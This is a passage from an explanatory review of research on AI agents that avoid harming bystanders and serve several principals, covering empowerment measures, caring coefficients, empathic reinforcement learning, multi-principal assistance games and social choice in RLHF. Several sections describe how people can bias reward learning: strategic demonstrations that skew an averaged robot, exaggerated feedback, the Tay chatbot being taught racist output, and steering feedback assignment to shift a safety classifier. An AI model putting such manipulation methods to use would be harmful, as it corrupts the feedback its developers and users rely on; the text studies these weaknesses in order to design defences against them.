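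This significantly lowered the user's reward. If pushing the box were the only way to free the user, and the bystander would lose three bits as a result, the new assistant would leave the user in the corner. Yang and colleagues don't settle whether that is a fault. An assistant that refuses to help its user when doing so would harm a bystander may be better for society, but the user might stop using it. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant needs to know what each of them can do.

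Empowerment can also miss what matters to a bystander. A control panel that can set ten lamps in any pattern but can't open the front door gives its user ten bits of empowerment. A panel with four buttons, one for each of the four things the user might want, gives only two. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the lamps. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment and the ability to attain goals were correlated, but different measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. This objection applies less to Disempower-Grid because Yang and colleagues also tracked rewards, and in the example grids the bystander's reward fell too.

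Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace empowerment with a measure of whether people can get what they might want. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success over a spread of uncertain chances. Somebody who can choose between four goals and be sure of attaining any of them has two bits of power. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a model of how they would act for each one.

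To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum runs over everyone affected and ξ sets how much the robot protects those with the least power. Suppose two people have one bit each, and an action would leave one with none and the other with three. Adding up their power gives 2 before and 3 after, so a robot that maximised the sum would act. With ξ = 1, P falls from 0 to about −0.17, so this robot would not. It would refuse however much the second person stood to gain. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three others could not justify taking one person's last bit. So far the evidence for this approach consists of proofs and toy examples. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to split resources fairly and follow social norms, but they have not yet tested it with people.

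### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues work with other people's rewards directly. Their agent carries out its task, and then others use the same space. While it works, the agent receives its ordinary task reward r₁ multiplied by a coefficient α₁. When it finishes in some final state s′, it receives an extra

γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F measures how well the others can expect to do from there. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own task.

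F is built from value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. The agent has a list of possible value functions with a probability P(V) for each, which could represent several people, or several guesses about one person. The researchers define F in three ways:

- The average version is Σ P(V) · V(s′), the expected future reward.
- The worst-case version is the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero.
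- The no-worsening version is Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. It counts losses compared with the start but gives no credit for gains.

Suppose two other people are weighted equally and each start at a value of 10. If the agent does nothing, both stay at 10. If it acts, one falls to 4 and the other rises to 20.

| Version | Score for doing nothing | Score for acting | Decision |
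|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 | Act |
| Worst case | 10 | 4 | Do nothing |
| No worsening | 10 | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 | Do nothing |

The average version lets one person's gain offset another's loss. The other two do not, but neither forbids harm, because a large enough task reward can still outweigh it. If acting also earned the agent five points of task reward, then with α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the agent would refuse to act only if α₂ were above 5/6 under the worst-case version, or above 5/3 under the no-worsening version.

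The score also depends only on each person's overall position. The researchers note that an agent could still cause a negative side effect and then do just enough good to make up for it. For example, it might break somebody's vase and then tidy their kitchen, and the score would not change.

In one example, six agents want to play with the same doll, one after another, and each enters by a different door. The first agent decides where to leave the doll. Under the average version, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the no-worsening version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would be worse for somebody.

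### Kitchens and keys

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues also rewards an agent for leaving its surroundings usable, but it assumes the next user is the agent itself. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared a version of this method with their average formula in a simulated kitchen. In each table cell, the first number is the extra steps the agent took to be considerate, and the second is the extra steps the next person then needed.

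| Scenario | Ignores others | Imagines itself as the next user | Considers the actual next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cleaning up peanuts | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Putting the salt back | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two considerate methods differ only when the next person differs from the agent. For example, if the next cook is allergic to peanuts, a quick wipe isn't enough and the kitchen needs disinfecting. If the agent is tall, it may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to get it. An impact penalty defined by the agent's own abilities also fails to account for these differences.

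A second environment, Craft-World, measures what consideration costs. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. In one experiment both were in the world at once, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied how much the first cared about the second:

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
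| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second agent's reward, it leaves with the key. Returning the key loses the first agent one point and saves the second 90, so it becomes worthwhile once that weight, α₂, exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. The first agent then loses eight points and the second saves eight, so their total doesn't change.

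In another experiment, the second agent arrived after the first had left, and the first could also carry extra materials to the factory for it. When α₂ was high enough, the first agent did this even though it lost more than the second gained, which lowered their average reward. Encouragingly, a tiny amount of concern for the second agent prevented most of the damage. That may be common when harm comes from carelessness, but the hallway shows that some harms can't be prevented so easily.

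These experiments were also easier than real situations would be, because the agent nearly always knew exactly what the others wanted and the others followed fixed policies. If the others are bound to do poorly, the final bonus can also give the agent an incentive never to finish its task, since finishing would bring a penalty. The researchers prove that the agent will finish if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting and finishing is possible, because an endless delay would then reduce its total reward without limit.

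### Swapping places

What if the agent knows nothing about a bystander's rewards? Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, have it assume that they are like its own. Their method, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the total future reward from each action. The agent imagines changing places with the other agent and uses its own network to estimate how good that position would be. It then trains a second network towards

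β · (value of its own position) + (1 − β) · (value of the other's position)

and acts on that. The parameter β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 it is an ordinary deep Q-network.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this with a robot and a cat in a small room. When the two collided, whichever had come from above or from the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it kept working, so a selfish robot had a reason to get rid of the cat, which was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less. They learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without hurting it. They had learned that collisions were bad for them and applied this to the cat, without being told that harming cats was bad.

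In the second test, a robot and a human shared a room with nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. If the robot took all nine, the total would be 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four would give 7.4. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

This kind of empathy fails when the other agent wants or needs different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may enjoy being plugged into the wall and a cat would not. The method follows the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated, but the agent often needs to treat them as they would like. In the kitchen, a robot without allergies would see nothing wrong with traces of peanut. The experiments also gave the robot a built-in way to construct the swapped view, even when the cat was out of sight,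 and included only one other agent.

Later work points to the same limit. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents estimate other agents' rewards from their own. This works best when all the agents have the same reward function, as they did in the main experiments. *EMOTE* (2023) compares its empathy-based method with an earlier one, Sympathy. In one setting, Sympathy failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. EMOTE's estimates were more consistent and nearly matched those of a benchmark.

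*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether empathy also protects objects. Its grid world is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The task itself rewards the agent only for reaching a goal quickly, and the researchers added a penalty for side effects, an empathy term, or both. The table shows results from two of their maps, one with an empty vat in the way and one with a person trapped in a vat off the agent's route.

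| Reward | Empty vats left intact | Trapped people rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

With the penalty alone, the agent protected vats but did not save the people inside them. On a third map, where the occupied vat stood in the agent's path, the agent with only the task reward saved the person 98.7% of the time because it smashed the vat to get past. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.3%. With empathy alone, the agent saved people but had no reason to spare an empty vat. The two terms cover different harms, which is a good argument for using both.

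However, the empathy term depended on the agent being able to experience the harm itself. During training, it could climb into a vat and get stuck, so it had its own experience of being trapped, but it could not have learned about an allergy this way.

### Where could knowledge of bystanders come from?

A considerate agent needs value functions for people it may never have met. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting these functions by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they leave the problem open. They warn that if the functions are wrong, an agent may harm people while appearing to help them.

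Learning from bystanders is harder than learning from a user. In CIRL, the user shares the robot's reward, so they gain by teaching it. A pedestrian who dislikes getting wet gains nothing by showing this to a car that gives their wishes no weight. If the car does give the pedestrian's wishes weight but also serves a passenger in a hurry, the pedestrian may gain by exaggerating. The robot would then have to allow for strategic behaviour, which CIRL does not need to model because the reward is shared.

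Bussmann and colleagues suggest an easier way to get evidence, which is to let the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. This would correct false empathy after the first mistake, provided the bystander notices the harm and knows what caused it. Heitzig and Potham propose avoiding individual data altogether by taking a broad set of possible human goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. The robot then wouldn't need evidence that a particular neighbour wanted to go out, only that people often want to use their front doors. It might still overlook an unusual need, such as a strictly peanut-free kitchen.

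Even if the agent knew what each person wants, their rewards would not be comparable. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden, and everyone loses one point per step. Multiplying Alice's losses by ten would affect the agent in the same way as making it care ten times as much about her. The coefficients could correct for this, but there is no agreed way to find the right ones.

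### Who sets the weights?

The garden example also shows how much the agent's behavior depends on those coefficients. The agent and a third person, Bob, both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. An agent with no concern for Alice walks through them. If it weighs her losses equally with its own, it goes around. If it weighs them ten times as heavily, it gives up 50 points for a fence that keeps Bob out as well. Ignoring the extra steps, the fence is worthwhile once the agent's weight on Alice exceeds 50/20, or 2.5. Bob then has to take the long way round, so a decision about how much Alice matters also leaves him worse off, though nobody consulted him.

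In all these experiments, the researchers chose the weights. They point out that the weights could also be negative, which would produce an agent that tries to make others worse off. A user who picks the weights has a reason to set them low, since the bystander bears the harm.

Developers of commercial systems already make this choice, but in words rather than numbers. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes guidance for Anthropic's Claude on conflicts between a user's wishes and other people's wellbeing. The guidance compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it does on instruction. That distinction matters for side effects, which by definition nobody asked for. Written guidance like this leaves the model to judge how much a given harm weighs,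 so it is more flexible than a coefficient but harder to check.

A fairness rule could replace some of these individual judgements. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving larger coefficients to people who can expect lower rewards, or combining the values of people within a group by a vote. Someone still has to choose the rule and decide who gets a vote. The same problem arises when an agent has several users who want different things, which the next section covers.

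Another option is to set a minimum welfare for each person and derive the weights from it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses such a floor, measured against a reference. Anyone the floor is actively protecting gets extra weight in the final decision. In the earlier example with two people, acting takes six points from one and gives ten to the other. With a weight of 0.5 each, the agent acts. It would stop if the first person's weight rose above about 0.83, so a floor at their starting value would have to add at least about 0.33 to their weight. The designer then has to choose the floor instead of guessing the extra weight.

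### Worse off than what?

Each of these methods compares a bystander's position with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether an outcome counts as harm. Suppose the current state is worth 10 to a woman in the next flat, and a leaking pipe will reduce that to 4 unless the robot closes a valve as it passes. Walking past counts as a loss of 6 if the robot compares the outcome with the starting state, but as no loss if it compares the outcome with what would have happened had it done nothing.

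The two references can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose she starts at 4 and is waiting for a delivery that would raise her to 10. The robot stops in the doorway and the courier gives up. She is no worse off than at the start, but six points worse off than if the robot had stayed out of the way. The no-worsening formula uses the starting state, so it would count the leak but not the lost delivery. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose it for simplicity and left other references to future work.

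Yang and colleagues compare their assistant with a reference assistant, which raises a similar question about which reference to choose. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes block the hallway by accident, so it is easy to do better. Compared with one that always cleared the bystander's path, even an assistant that never touched a box might count as disempowering. Their theorem holds for any reference, so it doesn't determine which one is right. Doing nothing is often the natural reference for a single robot, but is less clearly so when several agents cause damage together, because the others would have caused it even if one had done nothing.

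A reference can also protect things that people have no right to. If the woman next door has been parking in the user's space, asking her to stop makes her worse off than she was at the start and worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so both references would count a polite note as harm. To distinguish the note from blocking her hallway, the robot would need information about who is entitled to what, and none of the value functions in these experiments contains it.

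## What if the people an agent serves want different outcomes?

In a CIRL game with one human, the human and the robot share a reward, so the human gains by teaching the robot accurately. When the robot serves two people who want different outcomes, it pursues some combination of their rewards. Each person would prefer that it pursue only their own, so either may gain by misleading it.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and their robot dusts it every afternoon. The robot can open the window while it works, though its instructions don't cover this. Ana likes fresh air, so an open window is worth 6 points to her. Ben has hay fever, so he loses 4 points when it's open. Even if the robot knew both numbers exactly, it would still have to decide whose interests come first.

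Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, gave this problem a formal definition. A multi-principal assistance game has one robot and N humans, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. In the version they analyse, each human first gives one demonstration, τᵢ. The robot watches all the demonstrations and then acts alone. It should choose the trajectory τ that maximises

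W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ))

where W is a social welfare function, a rule for combining people's rewards. There are two common choices:

- The utilitarian rule adds the rewards together: W = Σ Rᵢ(τ).
- The egalitarian rule counts only the lowest: W = min Rᵢ(τ).

If a shut window is worth zero to both flatmates, the utilitarian robot opens it because the total value of opening it is 2. The egalitarian robot leaves it shut because opening it is worth −4 to Ben.

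People can gain by lying under both rules if the robot only asks them what they want. Under the utilitarian rule, Ben can claim that he would lose 10 points if the window were opened, and it stays shut. Ana can respond by claiming that she would gain 20. Under the egalitarian rule, Ana can claim that her reward is −5 with the window shut and 1 with it open. The lowest reward is then −5 with the window shut and −4 with it open, so the robot opens it. The robot could not detect this lie by watching Ana, because subtracting 5 from both options does not change her choices.

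### Gibbard's theorem

Learning from demonstrations instead of asking does not remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues show this with a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 about collective decisions that may involve chance. A decision procedure is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. Apart from a technical condition, every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of procedures that either allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose from a fixed menu of outcomes or lotteries.

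A robot that turns a finite set of possible demonstrations into a trajectory is a procedure of this sort, so the theorem applies to it. Limiting the robot to two outcomes, such as leaving a window open or shut, might be acceptable, because the household could vote and nobody would gain by voting for the option they liked less. But once the window can also be ajar, somebody may do better by demonstrating their second choice. Letting one person decide would remove that incentive, but it would ignore what everyone else wants.

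Economists often avoid the theorem by assuming limits on what people want, for example that everyone has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. They also charge people for their influence on the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues reject both options for their setting, because real reward functions can have several peaks and the robot and its users don't exchange money.

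### How one demonstrator can bias the robot

The theorem leaves open how hard it is to find a good lie. Fickinger and colleagues answer this for a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy IRL, as if they had all come from one noisily rational person. The robot assumes a reward of ω·φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists how much of each feature a trajectory contains and ω sets what each feature is worth. It picks the ω that makes the pooled demonstrations most likely. At that ω, its own behaviour matches the average demonstration:

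E[φ(τ_R)] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

Suppose the only feature is how many minutes the window is open during an hour of dusting. Ana wants 40 minutes and Ben wants 20. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot averages their demonstrations and opens the window for 30 minutes. To bring the average down to 20, Ben doubles his ideal, because there are two demonstrators, and subtracts Ana's 40 minutes. The result is zero, so he dusts with the window shut.

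In general, a demonstrator whose ideal is φ* should aim for

φ(τᵢ) = N·φ* − (the sum of everyone else's features)

or, if no possible demonstration achieves this, for the nearest one that does exist.

Ana can do the same calculation. Because Ben shows zero, she would need to show 80 minutes to get what she wants, so she shows the maximum of 60, and the robot goes back to 30. Neither can now get a better result by showing something different. Anyone who wants more than 30 minutes shows 60 and anyone who wants less shows zero, so the robot learns whether each person wants more or less than 30 minutes of fresh air, but not how much they want.

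A computer can find the best lie in polynomial time, even with many features and a long task. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the features depend only on how often the demonstrator takes each action in each square at each time step. On a grid of 30 squares with four moves and 40 steps, there are about 10²⁴ sequences of moves but only 4,800 of these frequencies. The frequencies must satisfy linear constraints, because whoever enters a square must be there at the next step. The liar therefore has to minimise a squared distance subject to these constraints, which requires knowing how the robot learns and what the others have demonstrated.

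*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same title, describes a test on a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 time steps. The strategic demonstrator valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. It did best by being honest when the other demonstrator wanted only the first feature, but did better by lying when the other wanted only the third, which was worthless to it. Both demonstrators were simulated and only one could lie, so the test shows that manipulation is feasible but not that people would do it.

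People have tried cruder versions. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people it talked to, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues compare the pranksters' extreme messages to Ben's shut window.

### Making lies expensive

Ben's lie costs him nothing if the demonstration is only for show. If he has to live in the flat while he gives it, he spends an hour without the fresh air he would have liked. Fickinger and colleagues propose to use this cost. They assume that each person chooses a demonstration to maximise

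β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_R)]

where β is now the weight that the person puts on the demonstration itself, compared with what the robot does afterwards.

If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, a person who demonstrates anything other than their favourite option loses at least one point, and each point lost counts as β. In a task with one step, they can gain at most M by influencing the robot, so honesty is always better if β > M. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between someone's best reward and any lower one. If the best option is worth 1 and the next best 0.99, β must exceed 100.

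Fickinger and colleagues state these bounds for tasks of any length, where M is the most a single step can be worth. But over T steps a demonstrator could gain as much as T·M by lying, so β seems to need to exceed T·M, or T·M/γ in the second case. In their gridworld, the strategic demonstrator became honest when β was above about 100, and the total reward then rose significantly. This threshold can't be compared directly with the bounds, because the program that computed the lies measured influence on the robot by a distance between features, not by reward.

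This condition is hard to meet. A person might spend an afternoon demonstrating to a robot that then works for years, which would make β very small. In the earlier paper, people take turns operating the robot, which then makes one decision by plurality vote. People are guaranteed to be honest if each has more than 2C/ε turns, where C caps the value of any option and ε is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best options. If C is 1 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 20 turns per person for one decision.

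Weaker consequences still reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on whether the window should be open, ajar or shut, with ties broken at random. Ana values these at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the others have voted for ajar and shut. An honest vote for open creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she does better by voting for ajar, which is worth 0.4. If she also has to live with the option she votes for while demonstrating it, and β is 1, honesty is worth 0.83 and lying 0.80. Of all the ways a person could divide one point among three options, the proportion that can make lying worthwhile falls from 1/3 at β = 0 to 1/9 at β = 1.

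However, this remedy is weakest for the kinds of damage that usually occur as side effects. If Ben doesn't care about Ana's vase, routes that spare it and routes that break it may be equally good for him. He can then pick whichever route influences the robot the way he wants, without giving up anything he cares about. Giving his choices real consequences could also lead to real vases being broken.

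Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, their choices can fail to reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it, so a robot that saw only their favourites would have no reason to choose it either. Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure in which people take turns operating the robot, and the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before. This gives people a reason to choose their other options in order of preference. The best option's total reward is then at most on the order of √(M log M) times what the procedure achieves, where M is now the number of options.

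### Keeping options open for several principals

An agent that does not yet know what its principals will agree on could avoid closing off any of their options. Turner proposed this in 2021 as an extension of attainable utility preservation, the impact penalty described earlier. In his example, one principal values only coffee and the other only tea. The agent makes one cup of each per turn, but it can switch permanently to making two cups of coffee or two cups of tea.

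If the principals agree on a weighted sum of their rewards, with weight θ on coffee, the agent specialises in one drink unless θ is exactly one half. At θ = 0.6, making both drinks is worth 1 per turn and making only coffee is worth 1.2. Specialising is a poor choice if the principals might renegotiate. Suppose the tea drinker later acquires a diamond that the coffee drinker badly wants. The tea drinker could have traded the diamond for control of the agent, but has no reason to if the agent can no longer make tea.

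Turner's agent receives the agreed mixture of rewards plus a bonus for what it could still do for each principal:

R(s) = θ·u_coffee(s) + (1 − θ)·u_tea(s) + [p / (1 − p)] · [θ·V_coffee(s) + (1 − θ)·V_tea(s)]

Here u is a principal's immediate reward, V is the most the agent could earn for that principal from state s onwards, and p is the chance per turn that the principals settle what they want. With θ = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, V is 19 for either drink while the agent can still make both. After a switch to coffee, V is 20 for coffee and 0 for tea. The bonus is proportional to 19 before the switch and 12 after it, so the agent keeps making both drinks if p is above about 3%.

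Turner's proposal could reduce side effects because the agent treats a change as harmful if any principal might have wanted to prevent it, even without knowing which of them will get their way. But the proposal assumes that the agent already knows each principal's reward, and it has no rule for setting θ or p. It doesn't ensure that the principals can correct the agent later. It also doesn't cover several agents, since an agent that could make tea might still stop another agent from making it. The formula protects only options that matter to a principal, so it gives no bonus for preserving a bystander's vase. Turner described the proposal as a first attempt after fewer than 20 hours' work and had not thought much about more than two principals.

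### Combining human feedback on language models

Conflicts between principals are also a practical problem for developers of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Researchers now commonly use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, to analyse conflicts between these people's preferences.

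According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), standard reward learning with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, an old voting measure. A response's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60% of people rank the window settings as open, ajar, shut, and the other 40% as ajar, shut, open. "Open" gets 60% of the vote against each alternative, so its score is 0.6. "Ajar" gets 40% against "open" and 100% against "shut", so it scores 0.7 and wins, even though a majority would rather have the window open. Favouring compromises in this way is attractive when the alternative would badly harm a minority, but near-copies of an option can change the result. If the data also contain three slightly reworded versions of "open",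 then "open" scores 0.54 and "ajar" 0.52, so "open" wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

Reward learning can also violate unanimity. A practical reward model scores all responses with the same limited set of parameters, so fitting most comparisons well may make it get others wrong. Researchers have proved that such a model can score one response above another even if everyone prefers the second. In principle, then, a learned reward could favour a side effect that everyone objects to.

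Pairwise comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. If a population splits evenly between two responses, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or the two halves may be bitterly opposed. An egalitarian rule needs to distinguish these cases, which takes more than one comparison per person. Under fairly mild conditions, two are enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that many of the answers people give do not express a stable preference.

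Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over any other policy's, instead of using a single score. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result is a lottery over all three. The approach has the best possible worst-case guarantee on total welfare, given anonymous comparisons. But a lottery is an odd way to decide whether to allow a permanent side effect, because an agent that avoids breaking a vase only some of the time will soon break it.

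### Strategic feedback

The people who give feedback can exaggerate, as Ana and Ben did. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods that estimate each person's reward and then combine the estimates, and proved that people can gain by lying under either one. In one example, the first labeller cares only about feature one and the second only about feature two. Option A contains half a unit of each feature, and option B contains three-quarters of a unit of feature one and none of feature two. If both labellers are honest, the utilitarian method chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature two, which could stand for unbroken vases, the method chooses B, which is worth 0.75 to the first labeller and nothing to the second.

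In the worst case, one strategic labeller can ruin the policy for everybody. But Kleine Buening and colleagues use an argument from voting theory to prove that a method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare when there are k labellers.

One compromise is to take the median of people's estimated values for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Suppose three flatmates value an open window at 6, 1 and −4. The mean and the median are both 1. If the third flatmate claims −40 instead, the mean falls to −11 but the median stays at 1. If the policy can adjust each feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

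Because the median discounts exaggerated claims of harm, it also misses some severe harm that is real. If the true values are 1, 1 and −40, perhaps because the third flatmate has serious asthma, the median is still 1 and the window opens.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* contains a similar result about random dictatorship, which settles each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The researchers did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. They also prove that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof if people answer without random error and the model faces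 the same mix of questions after training. This does not contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because each question in this proof is a choice between two options and a label counts as one vote, so nobody can exaggerate.

Other remedies pay people for truthful answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that research on such payments has mostly considered one worker at a time, and it studies several strategic workers at once. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) instead suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, and more detailed labels that reveal why people disagree.

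None of this helps if the person who collects the feedback is steering it. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who uses people's past answers to predict their future ones, and decides who judges which items accordingly. Everyone answers honestly and does the same amount of work as before, and each item gets the same number of judgements. In simulations using recorded judgements of chatbot safety, a model trained on the steered feedback flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe in one split of the data, compared with 16% when assignments ignored past answers. In another split the figures were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect varies a lot. With ratings of road hazards, the collector could move the model's average score about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. Fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past answers reduced the effect.

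These studies measured people's estimated welfare, their incentives to lie, or how a model scored text and videos, but none measured side effects. A method that fairly combines opinions about responses may still work poorly for opinions about what an agent does to a flat, where damage can be permanent and the people giving feedback may not notice it.

### One combined reward, or vetoes and bargains?

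The theoretical case for a single combined reward is strong. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's choices between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' rewards. A weighted sum also allows compromises that a veto would block, such as a brief draught for Ben that makes the flat much nicer for Ana.

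But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should get. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that, unless a small group may decide how to weigh everyone else's preferences, maximizing a utilitarian sum risks more conflict than following norms that everyone could agree to. It adds that disagreement does little damage when people can each run their own AI system without affecting others, but becomes dangerous when those systems impose substantial negative externalities. By that reasoning, a combined reward is hardest to defend when an agent's actions have side effects on other people.

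The welfare floor described earlier is one way to limit the harm. In the test on language-model responses, with 2,387 people, RLHF, the utilitarian optimum and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of what it took to protect a small number of people.

Vetoes protect people without any need to compare their rewards. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes that a group making up a given share of the population should be able to block roughly that share of the options, choosing those most harmful to it. Ana and Ben each make up half of their household, so each can block one of three window settings. If Ben blocks open and Ana blocks shut, the window stays ajar. But *k-Approval Veto* (2025) warns that strong protection for minorities greatly reduces overall welfare,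 and proposes rules with an adjustable balance between the two.

Giving groups veto power in proportion to their size also does little for a single person in a large group. In a building with a hundred residents, someone with severe asthma would hold 1% of the veto power and could not block any of three settings for the hall windows. That resident would need an individual right, such as a rule that the robot may not do anything that endangers a resident's health, however many others would benefit. Somebody would still have to decide which harms qualify, because otherwise one resident could stop every change they disliked.

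Bargaining lets people trade. A standard model, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of everyone's gains over a disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. If Ben multiplies all his rewards by ten, he can change which outcome has the largest sum of rewards but not which has the largest product of gains, so he gains nothing by exaggerating in that way. But the solution can favour people who are less averse to risk. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a risk-neutral agent gets two-thirds of a pie it divides with a risk-averse one.

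The disagreement point can also decide the outcome. If the window stays shut until the flatmates agree, Ben has no reason to accept an open one. If it stays open until they agree, Ana has no reason to accept a shut one. They can do better by bargaining over other matters as well. If having the robot open the window and iron Ben's shirts is worth 5 to Ana and 1 to Ben, both prefer that to a shut window. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) does not regard specifying a disagreement point as a significant assumption, since it is much like valuing any other action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers usually leave it implicit. The disagreement point matters a great deal for side effects, because the person who benefits from it can refuse to bargain.

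An agent could also simulate the bargain. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, then work out what those people would agree to if they negotiated. This could include neighbours as well as principals, and they would not have to meet. The result depends on how accurately the model predicts what they would say, and none of them has consented to it.

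The case for a veto is strongest when nobody can undo the damage or make up for it. If the robot opens the window and Ben objects, he can close it, and the robot can do something for him another day. If Ana wants the robot to throw out a box of old letters and Ben wants to keep them, the robot can leave the box alone until they agree. Ana loses some shelf space, but she can still get her way later, whereas Ben could never get the letters back if the robot threw them out.

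## What if several agents cause the damage together?

Robots can do damage together that none of them would do alone. Suppose robots and workers share a narrow warehouse corridor. People can squeeze past one robot carrying a large shelf, but nobody can get by if three robots carry shelves through at once. Each robot may have behaved perfectly in testing, because its makers tested it by itself and gave it a reward that ignores the other robots.

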